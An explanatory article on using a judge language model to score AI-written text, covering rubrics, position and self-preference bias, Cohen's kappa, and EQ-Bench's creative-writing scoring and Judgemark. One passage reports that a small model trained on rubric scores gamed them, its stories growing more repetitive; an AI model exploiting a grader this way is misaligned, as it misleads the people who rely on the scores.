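# Scoring AI-written text with a separate judge model, fixed rubrics, repeated runs and Cohen's kappa

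## How a judge model scores text and how agreement is measured

In LLM-as-a-judge, one large language model (LLM), the judge, grades text written by another, the candidate. The judge grades against a rubric, which is a fixed set of written criteria and score levels. Researchers and companies use this method for qualities that no simple program can check, such as whether a story is moving or a reply tactful. People can judge these qualities, but doing so takes time and money. A judge model's scores are useful only if they are fairly stable and fairly close to those of careful human readers, which is why much of the research on judge models measures both.

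Suppose a researcher has 100 short passages from a candidate model, each written to a different brief that names an emotional tone. One brief asks for 150 words about a woman clearing out her late father's workshop, in a tone of restrained grief without self-pity. The researcher wants a yes-or-no judgment on whether each passage's tone fits its brief.

Counting words such as "tears" and "loss" is not enough to judge how well a passage conveys grief, because a restrained passage may contain neither (the woman sorts screws into jars) and a maudlin one will have plenty. Overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a reference answer. Two good passages about the workshop might share almost none, and tacking a joke onto the end of a good passage would barely reduce its overlap. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng,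 Chiang and colleagues, 2023), the first systematic study of judge models, called such measures ineffective for open-ended questions. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Evaluation best practices*, also warns against relying only on BLEU or on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model.

A sentiment classifier comes closer because its labels at least describe feelings. It sorts text into classes such as positive, negative, neutral and mixed, and a good one can handle sarcasm. Another developer guide, Anthropic's *Define success criteria and build evaluations*, includes a test tweet, correctly labeled "negative", whose writer "loves" a five-hour flight delay. But restrained grief, self-pity and rage are all negative, so the label doesn't distinguish them. The classifier also isn't given the brief, so it can't judge whether a passage fits it.

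### The procedure

The researcher first runs the candidate model on all the briefs, saves the outputs and removes whatever identifies their source: model names, file labels and sentences in which a model introduces itself. Even neutral labels can bias the judge. When Zheng and colleagues showed Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, pairs of very similar answers, it favoured the first in 75% of cases. After they renamed the two assistants, the figure fell to 11%, so much of the apparent preference for the first answer was a preference for the name "Assistant A". Removing names also doesn't change the prose style, and a judge may favour a style like its own.

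Next the judge receives the brief, the passage and the rubric. The human raters should later get the same rubric, because otherwise their disagreements with the judge could come from different instructions. A rubric's description of a score level is called an anchor. Anthropic's guide gives an example similar to the tone task, in which a judge rates replies to 100 customer inquiries from 1 to 5 on how well each matches a target tone, such as "empathetic" or "patient". Its anchors describe only the ends of the scale ("not at all" and "perfectly" empathetic), which leaves the meaning of a 3 up to the judge. For the passages, a workable yes/no rubric might define "yes" to mean that most readers would come away with the feeling named in the brief and that no sentence works against that feeling. Applying this rubric still takes judgement, but less than an instruction to "rate the tone".

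The judge then returns its score in a fixed format that a program can read. In Zheng and colleagues' prompts, the judge writes a short explanation, then a verdict in brackets. A language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation can influence the score only if it comes first. OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend putting the reasoning before the score, although Anthropic's own tone example has the judge return only the number.

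Some of the judge's outputs will not fit the format, and the researcher should check which ones. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, check 210 short science answers against ten-point checklists. The program could not read 30 of the results, all from three of the fifteen questions. Two of those questions had no readable results, so the remaining data covered only thirteen questions.

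The researcher then has the judge score the same passages again, using new requests rather than stored answers, and records how often the verdicts change. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next. A majority vote over several runs reduces this random variation, but it doesn't correct consistent errors, such as a judge mistaking understatement for coldness on every run.

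Finally, people label a sample of the passages, called the validation set, and the researcher compares their labels with the judge's. The labellers should work without seeing the judge's labels, because people are easily swayed by them. When labellers disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The labellers called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%.

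A reliability statistic computed from the judge's verdicts alone, without human labels, can be a poor measure of the judge. Zhu shows this with KR-20, a coefficient that measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. KR-20 was 0.522 on Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts and 0.523 on the correct verdicts, which Zhu knew because he had built the answers himself, even though 4.7% of the judge's verdicts were wrong. The coefficient mostly reflected the set of answers. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate fixed, changing only the spread of quality among the answers moved it from 0.01 to 0.68. Zhu concludes that learning about the judge itself requires trusted labels or deliberate variation in how the judge is prompted.

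### Scoring one text or comparing two

The researcher has so far used pointwise scoring, in which the judge receives one text and gives it a score or a pass/fail verdict. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives two texts that answer the same brief and picks the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.

The number of judgements grows quickly in pairwise comparison. With ten candidate models and 100 briefs, pointwise scoring takes 1,000 judgements, while comparing every pair of models takes 4,500, or 9,000 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Both orders are needed because of position bias, the tendency to favour a text for being shown first or second. To measure this bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model older than GPT-4, answer each question twice, then had judge models compare the two nearly equal answers in both orders. The verdict stayed the same in 65%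 of cases for GPT-4, 46% for GPT-3.5 and 24% for Claude-v1. This was a hard test, since even people could not always tell the answers apart. To reduce the effect of the bias, they ran each comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the same answer won both times, with everything else a tie.

Pointwise scores can miss small differences that a side-by-side reading would catch, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. OpenAI's guide recommends pairwise comparison or pass/fail verdicts as the more reliable formats. However, the 2023 evidence for a large gap between pointwise and pairwise judging is thin. When Zheng and colleagues turned GPT-4's pointwise scores into comparisons and excluded ties, these matched human choices on first answers as often as its direct comparisons did (85%). With ties included, the pointwise scores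 matched somewhat less often, 60% against 66%.

Scoring each of the 100 passages separately suits this task because the researcher wants to know whether each one fits its brief. A comparison would show only which of two passages fits better, even if neither fits.

### Which model should judge

The usual advice, stated outright in OpenAI's guide, is to use the most capable model available. The reasoning is that a judge can apply a rubric only to what it detects, and irony or restraint is easy to miss. Some early evidence supports this. Zheng and colleagues padded 23 answers containing lists by adding reworded copies of the list items, which contributed nothing new. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rated the padded version higher 91% of the time, compared with only 9% for GPT-4.

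This is still an assumption, which later sections test against evidence. A capable model may be good at spotting padding and no better than a cheaper one at judging tone. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tests this directly by holding the rubric fixed and varying the judge, and its title states its thesis. However, it uses exam questions with official point values, where the rubric determines more of the score than it could for the workshop passage.

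The advice also conflicts with a second rule, that the judge should not be the model under test. Anyone testing the strongest model available has to break one of the two. A code comment in Anthropic's guide calls using a different model for the evaluation "generally best practice", but the next line of code uses Claude Opus 5, which also wrote the replies. How much the second rule matters depends on how strongly judges favour their own text.

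### The 2023 results

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), a study of judge models small enough to run locally, cites two works from 2023. In G-Eval, GPT-4 filled in evaluation forms with explicit criteria. Zheng and colleagues reported that strong judges agree with humans over 80% of the time, a figure that people still repeat.

The figure comes from MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories such as writing, reasoning and coding, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered the questions, and both GPT-4 and 58 human labellers compared the answers in pairs. The labellers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. Zheng and colleagues computed how often two randomly chosen raters agreed on a randomly chosen question.

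| Who is compared | First answer, ties kept | First answer, ties dropped | Follow-up, ties kept | Follow-up, ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human | 66% | 85% | 66% | 85% |
| Two humans | 63% | 81% | 67% | 82% |
| Two random raters | 33% | 50% | 33% | 50% |

The "over 80%" agreement holds only when ties are dropped, and cases where GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers swapped places count as ties. For the first answers, dropping ties removes 36% of the votes, presumably including many of the harder ones.

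GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other, but this does not make it a better judge than they were. A rater who always gives the majority's answer will match a random person more often than another random person does. If two people agree 81% of the time, such a rater would match a person between 81% and 89% of the time. The figure would be 89% if every question divides people to the same degree, and 81% if they are unanimous on most questions and evenly split on the rest. GPT-4's 85% was already in that range, so MT-Bench had little room to show any improvement.

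Results from judge models three years newer support this. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time. They ran the judges on MT-Bench comparisons in March and April 2026. Excluding ties, the judges matched the human labels 79% to 85% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues also checked whether judge models favour their own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher, while GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. But the judges also favoured some other models, and the data were limited, so the researchers said they could not determine whether the bias existed.

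GPT-4 and Claude-v1 are many generations behind current models, so their results don't show how well a current judge would perform. OpenAI's guide nevertheless repeats the 2023 sentence about matching human preferences and "over 80% agreement" almost word for word. It replaces GPT-4 with GPT-4.1 but gives no new measurement.

### Agreement with itself, with other judges and with people

A judge can be called reliable because its scores agree with its own earlier scores for the same passages (test-retest reliability), with other judge models' scores, or with people's scores. Each kind of agreement takes a different experiment to measure, and good results on one do not guarantee good results on another.

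A judge is reliable if its scores are consistent, and valid if they track the quality they are meant to measure. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measurement in AI, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. A judge needs some consistency to be valid, but even a perfectly consistent judge can be worthless. Norman and colleagues give the example of one that always picks the first of two answers, which would score perfectly on a test-retest check.

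Adding more judges does not solve this, since the judges can share a mistake. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rate legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The judges were consistent with one another, but their correlation with the average rating of three human annotators was only 0.16 to 0.33, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is none. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) also distinguishes consensus among models from agreement with people, and finds the gap hard to close through training. By its geometric measure, no stage of extra training turned the judges toward the human ratings by more than 3.5%.

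Agreement with people is usually the best available evidence of validity, but the level of agreement depends on how several people's labels are combined. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items and with the majority of the experts on 51%. Any report of agreement for the 100 passages should therefore state how many people read each one and how their labels were combined.

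### Cohen's kappa

Suppose one careful human reader labels all 100 passages, and the results line up with the judge's as follows.

| | Human: yes | Human: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: yes | 62 | 12 | 74 |
| Judge: no | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The two raters give the same label to 62 + 18 = 80 passages, so the raw agreement is 0.80. Much of this agreement would be expected by chance, because both raters say yes most of the time and would often match even if neither had read the passages.

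Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed raw agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each rater handed out labels at random while keeping to their own overall share of yes and no. In the table the judge says yes to 74% of the passages and the human to 70%. By chance both would say yes to 0.74 × 0.70 = 0.518 of them, and both would say no to 0.26 × 0.30 = 0.078. Together that makes p_e = 0.596, and so

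κ = (0.80 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.204 / 0.404 ≈ 0.50.

The judge's level of agreement is about halfway between chance and perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters disagree more than they would by chance.

The correction for chance matters because a judge that says yes to everything would still agree with this human on 70 of the 100 passages, only ten fewer than the real judge. Its chance agreement is also 0.70, so its kappa is 0.

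The same correction lowers the MT-Bench figures. If p_e is set to the agreement between two random raters, GPT-4's 85% agreement without ties becomes 0.70, and its 66% with ties becomes about 0.49. These values are rough because random raters would use every label equally often, whereas Cohen's formula uses how often each rater actually chose each label.

Kappa also doesn't show which rater is more lenient. In the table, the judge passes 12 of the 30 passages that the human rejected (40%) and rejects 8 of the 70 that the human passed (11%). The 40% is probably the most useful number for someone who wants to catch passages with the wrong tone, but neither raw agreement nor kappa shows it. Zhu therefore recommends reporting both error rates. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also lenient in his test, crediting answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked and denying them credit for only 0.1% of the points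 they contained.

A sample of 100 passages also gives an imprecise estimate of kappa. The usual approximation for kappa's standard error is √(p_o(1 − p_o)/n) / (1 − p_e), which is about 0.10 here. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.31 to 0.70, so the researcher could not tell from this sample alone whether the judge was mediocre or rather good.

Kappa values have conventional labels (0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial"), but the kappa between two humans on the same items is a better standard for a judge. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, reports both kappas. Six annotators labelled 90 model responses, two people to each response, and the judge labelled the same 90. The judge and the humans agreed on 86.7% of labels, with a kappa of 0.71, and the humans agreed with each other on 88.9%, with a kappa of 0.76, so on that rubric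 the judge agreed with people nearly as well as they agreed with each other. The same raw agreement can give different kappas, because chance agreement depends on how often each label occurs. One study in the healthcare review had the same raw agreement as the table above, 0.80, and a kappa of 0.59.

Plain kappa treats all disagreements as equal. This suits yes-or-no labels but not a five-point scale, where scores of 1 and 5 differ far more than scores of 4 and 5. Weighted kappa counts larger disagreements more heavily. With quadratic weights, the most common kind, a gap of one point counts 1 and a gap of four points counts 16. Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to any number of raters and still works when some ratings are missing. It is 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. If the researcher had three readers and one stopped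 after sixty passages, alpha could still use all the labels.

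## The EQ-Bench creative writing test and its rubric

EQ-Bench is a website that ranks language models on emotional intelligence and writing. Its Creative Writing test, now in version 3, first scores pieces individually against a rubric, then compares models in pairs to determine their places on the leaderboard.

### The stories and their rubric scores

The test has 32 prompts. One calls for an Asimov-style chapter in which armed diplomats summon a Mars settler to a meeting, and another for a love scene between two art students in a darkroom. According to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?* ("What is Creative Writing v3?"), a Japanese guide that quotes EQ-Bench's documentation, the test's developers picked tasks that expose models' weaknesses in areas such as humour, romance, spatial detail and unusual narrators. The strongest models had scored so well on version 2 that the judge could no longer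 tell them apart.

Each candidate answers every prompt three times, which makes 96 stories. Each "iteration" is a new story rather than a second judgement of the same one. The candidate writes at a temperature of 0.7, which leaves some randomness in its choice of words. According to the documentation of an older EQ-Bench writing test, this is why the output varies between iterations. A difference between two iterations can therefore come from the writing, the judging or both. The averages are still steady, with EQ-Bench (2025) listing ten iterations for Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose average scores fall between 84.1 and 85.1.

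The judge has changed over time. The Japanese guide names Claude Sonnet 4, but in December 2026 EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs* named GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the rubric judge, running at low reasoning effort. Descriptions of the comparison stage name Claude Sonnet. A new judge can change the scores even if the stories stay the same, and the older documentation warns against comparing results across judges. In December 2025, before the GLM label appeared, *Sample Outputs* showed a first-iteration average of 87.9 for OpenAI's o3. DeepSeek-R1 now has 70.1 under GLM-5.3, but the gap of almost 18 points doesn't show which model writes better.

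The judge writes an analysis of each story and then gives it 22 marks from 0 to 20. The comparison stage has its own nine criteria. The table shows the criteria that concern emotion, imagery and overwrought prose, with an asterisk where a high mark is bad.

| Subject | Rubric stage | Comparison stage |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | Emotionally Engaging; Emotionally Complex; Well-earned Lightness or Darkness; Incongruent Ending Positivity*; Unearned Transformations* | No criterion names it |
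| Imagery | Imagery and Descriptive Quality | World and atmosphere; coherence, which includes metaphor |
| Overwrought prose | Purple Prose*; Overwrought* | Avoiding flowery verbosity and showy vocabulary; avoiding gratuitous metaphor |

Nine of the 22 rubric criteria describe faults, and the other 13 describe merits. The published scores are consistent with subtracting each fault mark from 20, adding the merit marks, and dividing the total by the maximum of 440. DeepSeek-R1's Asimov chapter got 186 points for merits and 66 for faults, so its score is (186 + 9 × 20 − 66) / 440, or 68.2%.

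Mixing merits and faults in one list seems to cause scoring errors. In EQ-Bench's *Sample Outputs* for GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, the judge gave the Asimov chapter 15 out of 20 for Purple Prose, even though it described the prose as "clean and readable". It criticized stiff dialogue and "exposition dumps" but gave only 8 for Weak Dialogue and 7 for Tell-Don't-Show. These marks would make sense if the judge treated a high mark as good on every criterion.

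On that reading, the chapter should have scored 58.6 rather than the published 53.2, and GPT-4.1-mini's darkroom story 66.8 rather than 55.0. The same judge seems to have marked DeepSeek-R1's versions in the right direction. DeepSeek-R1's darkroom story scored 80.2, about 25 points above GPT-4.1-mini's, and nearly 12 of those points may come from the judge misreading the scale. Two stories are too few to show how common the error is. It would be easy to prevent by wording every criterion so that a higher score is better, as the comparison stage does with "avoids".

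### From comparisons to an Elo rating

The rubric scores give each model a provisional rating. The judge then compares that model's stories with those of models near it in the ranking. It picks a winner on each of the nine criteria and marks the margin with one to five plus signs.

EQ-Bench turns these results into an Elo rating, a system that comes from chess. Each player has a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will do against each other. Player A's expected score against player B is

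E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the ratings, a win counts 1 and a draw counts ½. Equal ratings give 0.50, a lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. After a game, A's rating changes by K(S_A − E_A), where S_A is the actual result and K sets the size of the step. With K = 32, a favourite who leads by 200 points gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. Surprising results therefore move the ratings most.

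The Creative Writing test uses Glicko, a rating system similar to Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The test gives clear wins more weight than narrow ones and repeats the process until the ratings settle. For its separate test of emotional intelligence in roleplay, EQ-Bench uses the Bradley-Terry model, which also predicts results from rating differences but fits all the ratings at once.

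Finally, EQ-Bench fixes DeepSeek-R1's score at 1500 and that of the much weaker Ministral 3B at 200. This keeps scores from drifting when new models are added. But it also stretches or shrinks all the gaps between scores, so a 400-point lead on the leaderboard need not mean an expected score of 0.91.

None of the nine comparison criteria covers whether a story is moving or has the right tone, although "character authenticity and insight" comes close. A model could therefore write moving stories and gain little in the comparisons. For anyone who consults the leaderboard about emotional writing, the emotion marks from the rubric stage are more relevant, despite their problems.

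### Why a second benchmark gave up rubric averages

The LLM Creative Story-Writing Benchmark, which Lech Mazur publishes on GitHub, has moved further from rubric scores than EQ-Bench and no longer ranks models by them. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes the original design. Each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words, and each story had to include ten assigned elements, such as an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven judge models scored every story on a 16-question rubric, and each writing model's result was its average score from 0 to 10. In the current version, judge models compare two stories written for the same elements, and a statistical model turns the margins between them into ratings.

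The closest thing to a stated reason in the project's description is that both stories in a comparison answer the same brief, so neither model benefits from an easier prompt. This is sensible, but it is a weak argument against the old scores, because averaging also evens out differences in difficulty if every model gets the same 500 briefs.

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, gives a stronger argument. Small gaps on a 0–100 scale are hard to interpret, and the scale can drift between prompts, subjects and judges. In a comparison, the judge only decides which text is better. This discards the size of the difference, but Sood thinks that can be worthwhile when that information is mostly unstable.

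*Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), which uses judge models to train story-writing models, makes the same point mathematically. A text's win rate against others stays the same if the judge's scores change in any way that preserves their order. A judge that gives every text three extra points, or bunches good texts between 85 and 90, produces the same win rates as long as it still ranks the texts in the same order.

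Win rates may also be harder to game. When the researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on rubric scores, a measure of repeated phrases in its stories rose from 11.5 to 13.6, and stray non-English tokens appeared. Their own method, which used comparisons, brought repetition down to 7.5. But it also changed the criteria during training, so the improvement may not be due to the comparisons.

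The drawback is that ratings have meaning only relative to the other models in the pool. Epoch AI points out that a model's rating can change even if its stories don't, because the benchmark re-estimates all ratings when models are added or removed. Epoch AI therefore froze its copy of the data at the last 0–10 leaderboard, from August 2025.

### Biases, controlled and not

EQ-Bench tries to control for several biases in judging. It cuts texts to 4,000 characters so that longer stories don't win for their length, and it controls for the order in which the judge sees the stories. Two of the nine comparison criteria penalize showy vocabulary and excessive metaphor, since the judge may otherwise reward them as good writing.

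The cut to 4,000 characters leaves about 700 words of English, but both the Asimov and the darkroom prompt ask for 1,000. The rubric judge evidently receives whole stories, because its comments mention their last lines, so the cut presumably applies to the comparisons. If so, the comparisons, which decide the ranking, usually leave out the ending, which often determines whether the emotion in a restrained story feels earned.

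EQ-Bench also lists sources of judge bias that it doesn't control for. The judge may prefer its own writing, a concern that now extends to GLM models in the rubric stage. It may favor cheerful or dark stories, though which is unknown, and it may like the stock phrases that language models overuse. It punishes erotic writing harshly. The site publishes separate counts of stock phrases, repetition and long words, so readers can check some of this. According to EQ-Bench, the scores reflect the judge's taste and can't replace reading the stories.

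Surge AI thinks EQ-Bench's judge model is bad at assessing writing. It reports that the model's grading agreed with expert writers "as little as 43% of the time", when random guessing would give 50% if there were no ties. But 43% is the lowest figure, and the judge Surge describes was based on Claude 3.7, which is long out of date. Surge also has an interest in the result, because it sells human evaluation and runs a rival leaderboard.

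In its main example, the prompt asked for a story about going from high school to college in the style of the novelist Rita Mae Brown. One model packed its story with metaphors, including four in the first five sentences. Several expert readers all preferred the other story, but the EQ-Bench judge preferred the one with the metaphors. The judge scored the plainer story higher on both criteria that penalise overwriting, by one plus sign on one and two on the other. On the other seven criteria, the overwritten story won by a total of 28 plus signs. Adding a criterion against purple prose does little good if the same prose earns high marks for originality, atmosphere and writing quality.

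In another of Surge AI's examples, the task was a text message from a distraught mother, and the judge praised the worse reply for its transitions and varied sentence structure. This example is a less fair test of EQ-Bench, because its criteria are meant for fiction, and one such as "World and atmosphere" is little help in judging a text message.

A larger test of a similar judge gave better results. *LitBench* used 2,480 pairs of Reddit stories with known human preferences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the general-purpose judges, picked the preferred story 73% of the time, and models trained on such preferences reached 78%. The prompts, stories and readers differed from Surge AI's, so the results of the two tests don't contradict each other. Reddit users may also be more forgiving of metaphors than professional writers are.

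Another worry is that EQ-Bench mostly measures general ability. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between EQ-Bench ratings and scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam of academic knowledge and reasoning. But the creative writing ratings on Chatbot Arena, which come from votes by human users, correlate with MMLU-Pro even more strongly. Either stronger models write better, or people and judge models share some habits.

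### Judgemark, a test of the judges

EQ-Bench also tests judge models with a benchmark called Judgemark. The EQ-Bench site now lists a second version. In the first version, each judge scored 361 stories, 19 from each of 19 models, on 36 narrow criteria. The judge saw the writing prompt, an example response, the story and long scoring instructions, so the test also measured whether the judge could follow a complicated prompt.

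A useful judge should separate strong writers from weak ones. Judgemark measures this in two ways. The simpler one is the standard deviation of the 19 models' average scores, which is large if the judge spreads them out. The other is the F-statistic from an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between models with the differences among stories by the same model:

F = (19 × the variance of the models' averages) / (the average variance among one model's stories).

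Suppose the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scores of one model's stories typically have a standard deviation of 2 points, F is 19/4, or 4.75. If they have a standard deviation of 4 points, F is 19/16, or about 1.2, which is close to the value of 1 expected when the models don't really differ. A judge can raise its standard deviation just by using more of the scale, but this doesn't affect F, because doubling every gap between models also doubles the spread within each model's scores.

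The final Judgemark score is the average of four numbers, each rescaled from 0 to 1. Two are the standard deviation and F. The other two measure how well the judge's scores match the models' results on EQ-Bench's emotional intelligence test and on Chatbot Arena, one by the size of the scores (Pearson correlation) and one by their order (Kendall correlation). Separate columns show how far a judge's scores for itself and for models of its own family differ from the predicted scores, although the authors warn that the samples are small.

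None of the four numbers compares the judge's scores with the judgments of people who read the same stories. A judge that gave higher scores to stories with long words could separate models very well if some models reliably used more of them. Its scores would also match Chatbot Arena if those models happened to be the stronger ones. Judgemark can expose a judge that gives every model the same score, but a good result doesn't show that the judge can recognize good writing.

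### One rubric or many separate questions

EQ-Bench has its judge give all 22 marks in one reply. An alternative is to ask about each criterion separately, so that the judge can concentrate on one at a time. The evidence is mixed, and which method is better depends on what the scores are for.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares five ways of grading open-ended answers. The simplest gave the judge a single rubric. Metaprompting had a model refine the rubric first, and a tool called DSPy optimised the prompt automatically. Of the other two methods, one split the task into a list of items and the other into a tree of smaller criteria. The researchers tested the methods with five language models on persuasive essays, two sets of biology tasks and a test of harmful replies, all with expert grades.

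The single rubric performed best, cutting the average error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline graders. In several cases it agreed with the experts as closely as non-experts did, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Breaking the rubric into smaller criteria consistently did worse. The list of items helped at most with small models or very long lists, while DSPy tended to overfit to the synthetic examples used for tuning. The non-expert comparison was a small pilot and none of the tasks was fiction, so the result applies only loosely to stories. It is still a good reason not to assume that a more elaborate rubric is better.

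*Rubric Curriculum RL* argues the opposite for a different purpose. Suppose a judge compares two stories on tone alone, and the true difference in tone is Δ. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that it prefers the first story is σ(βΔ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability and β is the judge's sensitivity. If the judge instead gives one overall verdict on several criteria, the probability becomes

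σ(β(αΔ + Z)),

where α is the weight that tone gets in the verdict and Z is the weighted difference on everything else. How much a verdict reveals about Δ (its Fisher information) depends on how much the probability moves when Δ changes. For a close contest, an overall verdict carries α² times as much information about tone as a verdict on tone alone. With nine equally weighted criteria, α is 1/9 and α² is 1/81, so it would take about 81 overall verdicts to learn as much about tone as from one direct question.

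Even this overstates how informative the overall verdict is, because it treats Z as known. In practice, a story may win on plot and lose on tone, and the verdict alone won't show this. But the derivation also overstates how informative the separate question is, because it assumes that a judge asked about tone responds only to tone. A judge that likes a story overall may score it higher on everything, and the Rita Mae Brown story gives some reason to suspect this.

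The two results are reasonably compatible. Dev and colleagues measured how close the final grade came to an expert's, and a grader that splits the rubric must also combine the separate marks with the right weights. The mathematical result applies to someone who wants to know about one quality. A researcher who cares only about the tone of the workshop passages should ask only about tone and doesn't need the other 21 marks.

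Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether a judge's overall verdicts are consistent with its separate marks. Their measure, schematic adherence, is the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the judge's marks on the rubric can explain. If the share is low, something outside the rubric is driving the verdict. EQ-Bench's marks would allow a version of this test, because one of the 22 marks is "Overall Impression".

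### Scale length and anchors

EQ-Bench's 0–20 scale has 21 levels, so the judge must distinguish a 13 from a 14 for emotional engagement. A January 2026 study of grading scales found that models' scores agreed most with people's on a 0–5 scale. That favours short scales, although the best length probably also depends on how many levels the rubric can describe in words.

In *Playing with Words, Improving with Rewards* (2026), the judge prompt for EQ-Bench stories describes four criteria at four levels each, from "Novice" to "Exceptional", and the judge must then give a single creativity score between 1 and 100. These descriptions may help the judge assess the story, but they don't define the difference between a 62 and a 68.

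Anchors work best when they describe something the judge can find in the text. *CLIN* (2026), a framework for judging short Persian literary texts, includes a revised scale for originality. A 1 means a recognisable cliché or a very predictable pair of words, a 2 means a small twist on a familiar phrase, and a 3 means an unexpected combination with no cliché. Two raters might still disagree about what counts as familiar, but they would be applying the same criterion.

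*Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead gives its human raters a 0–3 scale tied to everyday standards. A 3 is comparable to work in a literary magazine, and a 1 is comparable to a middle-school essay. The levels are easy to understand because most people can picture these examples. But they describe a general standard of writing, so a polished passage could score well even if its tone is entirely wrong.

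*CLIN* also lists a criterion for emotion: "How strongly and vividly does the text convey emotions". For the workshop brief, which calls for restrained grief, this criterion is misleading as well as vague, because a judge that rewards strong feeling will give a higher score to a passage in which the woman sobs over her father's toolbox. Its advantages are that it is short, works for any text, and leaves room for effects that nobody thought to list.

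A version with anchored levels could look like this:

- 3: Grief is the main feeling. It comes through in what the woman does and notices, and nothing asks the reader to pity her.
- 2: Grief is the main feeling, but a sentence or two explains it needlessly or asks for pity.
- 1: The passage is sad, but a reader would more likely call it self-pitying or sentimental than grieving.
- 0: The passage conveys little sadness, or its tone works against the brief throughout.

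The anchors give the judge and the human raters the same definition of a 2. Near misses get partial credit, and weighted kappa can treat a disagreement between 2 and 3 as minor. But each level combines several conditions, so a passage that has no self-pity but never quite suggests grief doesn't fit any level well. The anchors also apply to only one brief, so the researcher would have to write new ones for the other 99 or find wording general enough for all of them.

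The same criterion as yes/no checks could be:

- Would most readers name grief as the main feeling?
- Does the passage show the grief mainly through actions, objects or details?
- Is it free of sentences that ask the reader to pity the woman?
- Does the tone hold until the last sentence?

The checks make disagreements easier to trace because the researcher can calculate a separate kappa for each one. If the judge and the human readers agree on three checks but not on the one about pity, the researcher knows which wording to fix. However, the checks don't measure degree. A single self-pitying sentence fails the third check, as does a page of them, and a simple total weights all four checks equally. The second check could even fail a good passage in which the woman says plainly, once, that she misses him.

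Checks that nearly every passage passes are another problem, because they raise the scores without distinguishing between passages. A September 2026 study found that the text of a rubric alone predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance. Some of this predictability is harmless, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. But if the verdict can be predicted from a check's wording, the check doesn't measure much about the passage. Running the checks on a few deliberately bad passages, such as the maudlin one, would be an easy way to find out.

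A passage can pass every check and still be lifeless. Surge AI gives the example of an eight-line poem about the moon, which satisfies a checklist if it is a poem, has eight lines and is about the moon. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) addresses this with two sets of scores. The judge marks each explicit requirement as violated, partly satisfied or satisfied (0, 0.5 or 1), and separately rates the story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including craft, originality and characterisation. The checklist does not affect those ratings, so a story can satisfy every requirement and still get a 2 for originality.

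## Judging metaphors against human ratings

A metaphor describes one thing, the target, in terms of another, the source. In "grief is a tide", grief is the target and the tide is the source. Psycholinguists usually call these the "topic" and the "vehicle". In EQ-Bench's comparison stage, the judge model assesses whether the metaphors in a text are coherent. "Coherent" could mean that the source fits the target because the two share a property that matters. It could also mean that the image suits its context, including the tone of the passage, or that successive images don't clash, so that a reader who pictures one can go on to picture the next.

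Suppose a candidate model answers the workshop brief, which calls for restrained grief, with this:

> Her grief was a tide, and every drawer she opened let in a little more of it. By noon the tide had put down roots. She hummed over the jars, a cheerful little kettle, and went on sorting his screws.

| Image | Does the source fit the target? | Does the image suit the context? | Does it go with the image before it? |
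|---|---|---|---|
| Grief as a tide | Yes, both rise slowly and can't be held back | Yes | (first image) |
| Grief as a rooted plant | Yes, both are hard to remove | Yes | No, a tide can't have roots |
| The woman as a kettle | Yes, both hum | No, it is comic and cheerful | Yes, it describes the woman and leaves the grief alone |

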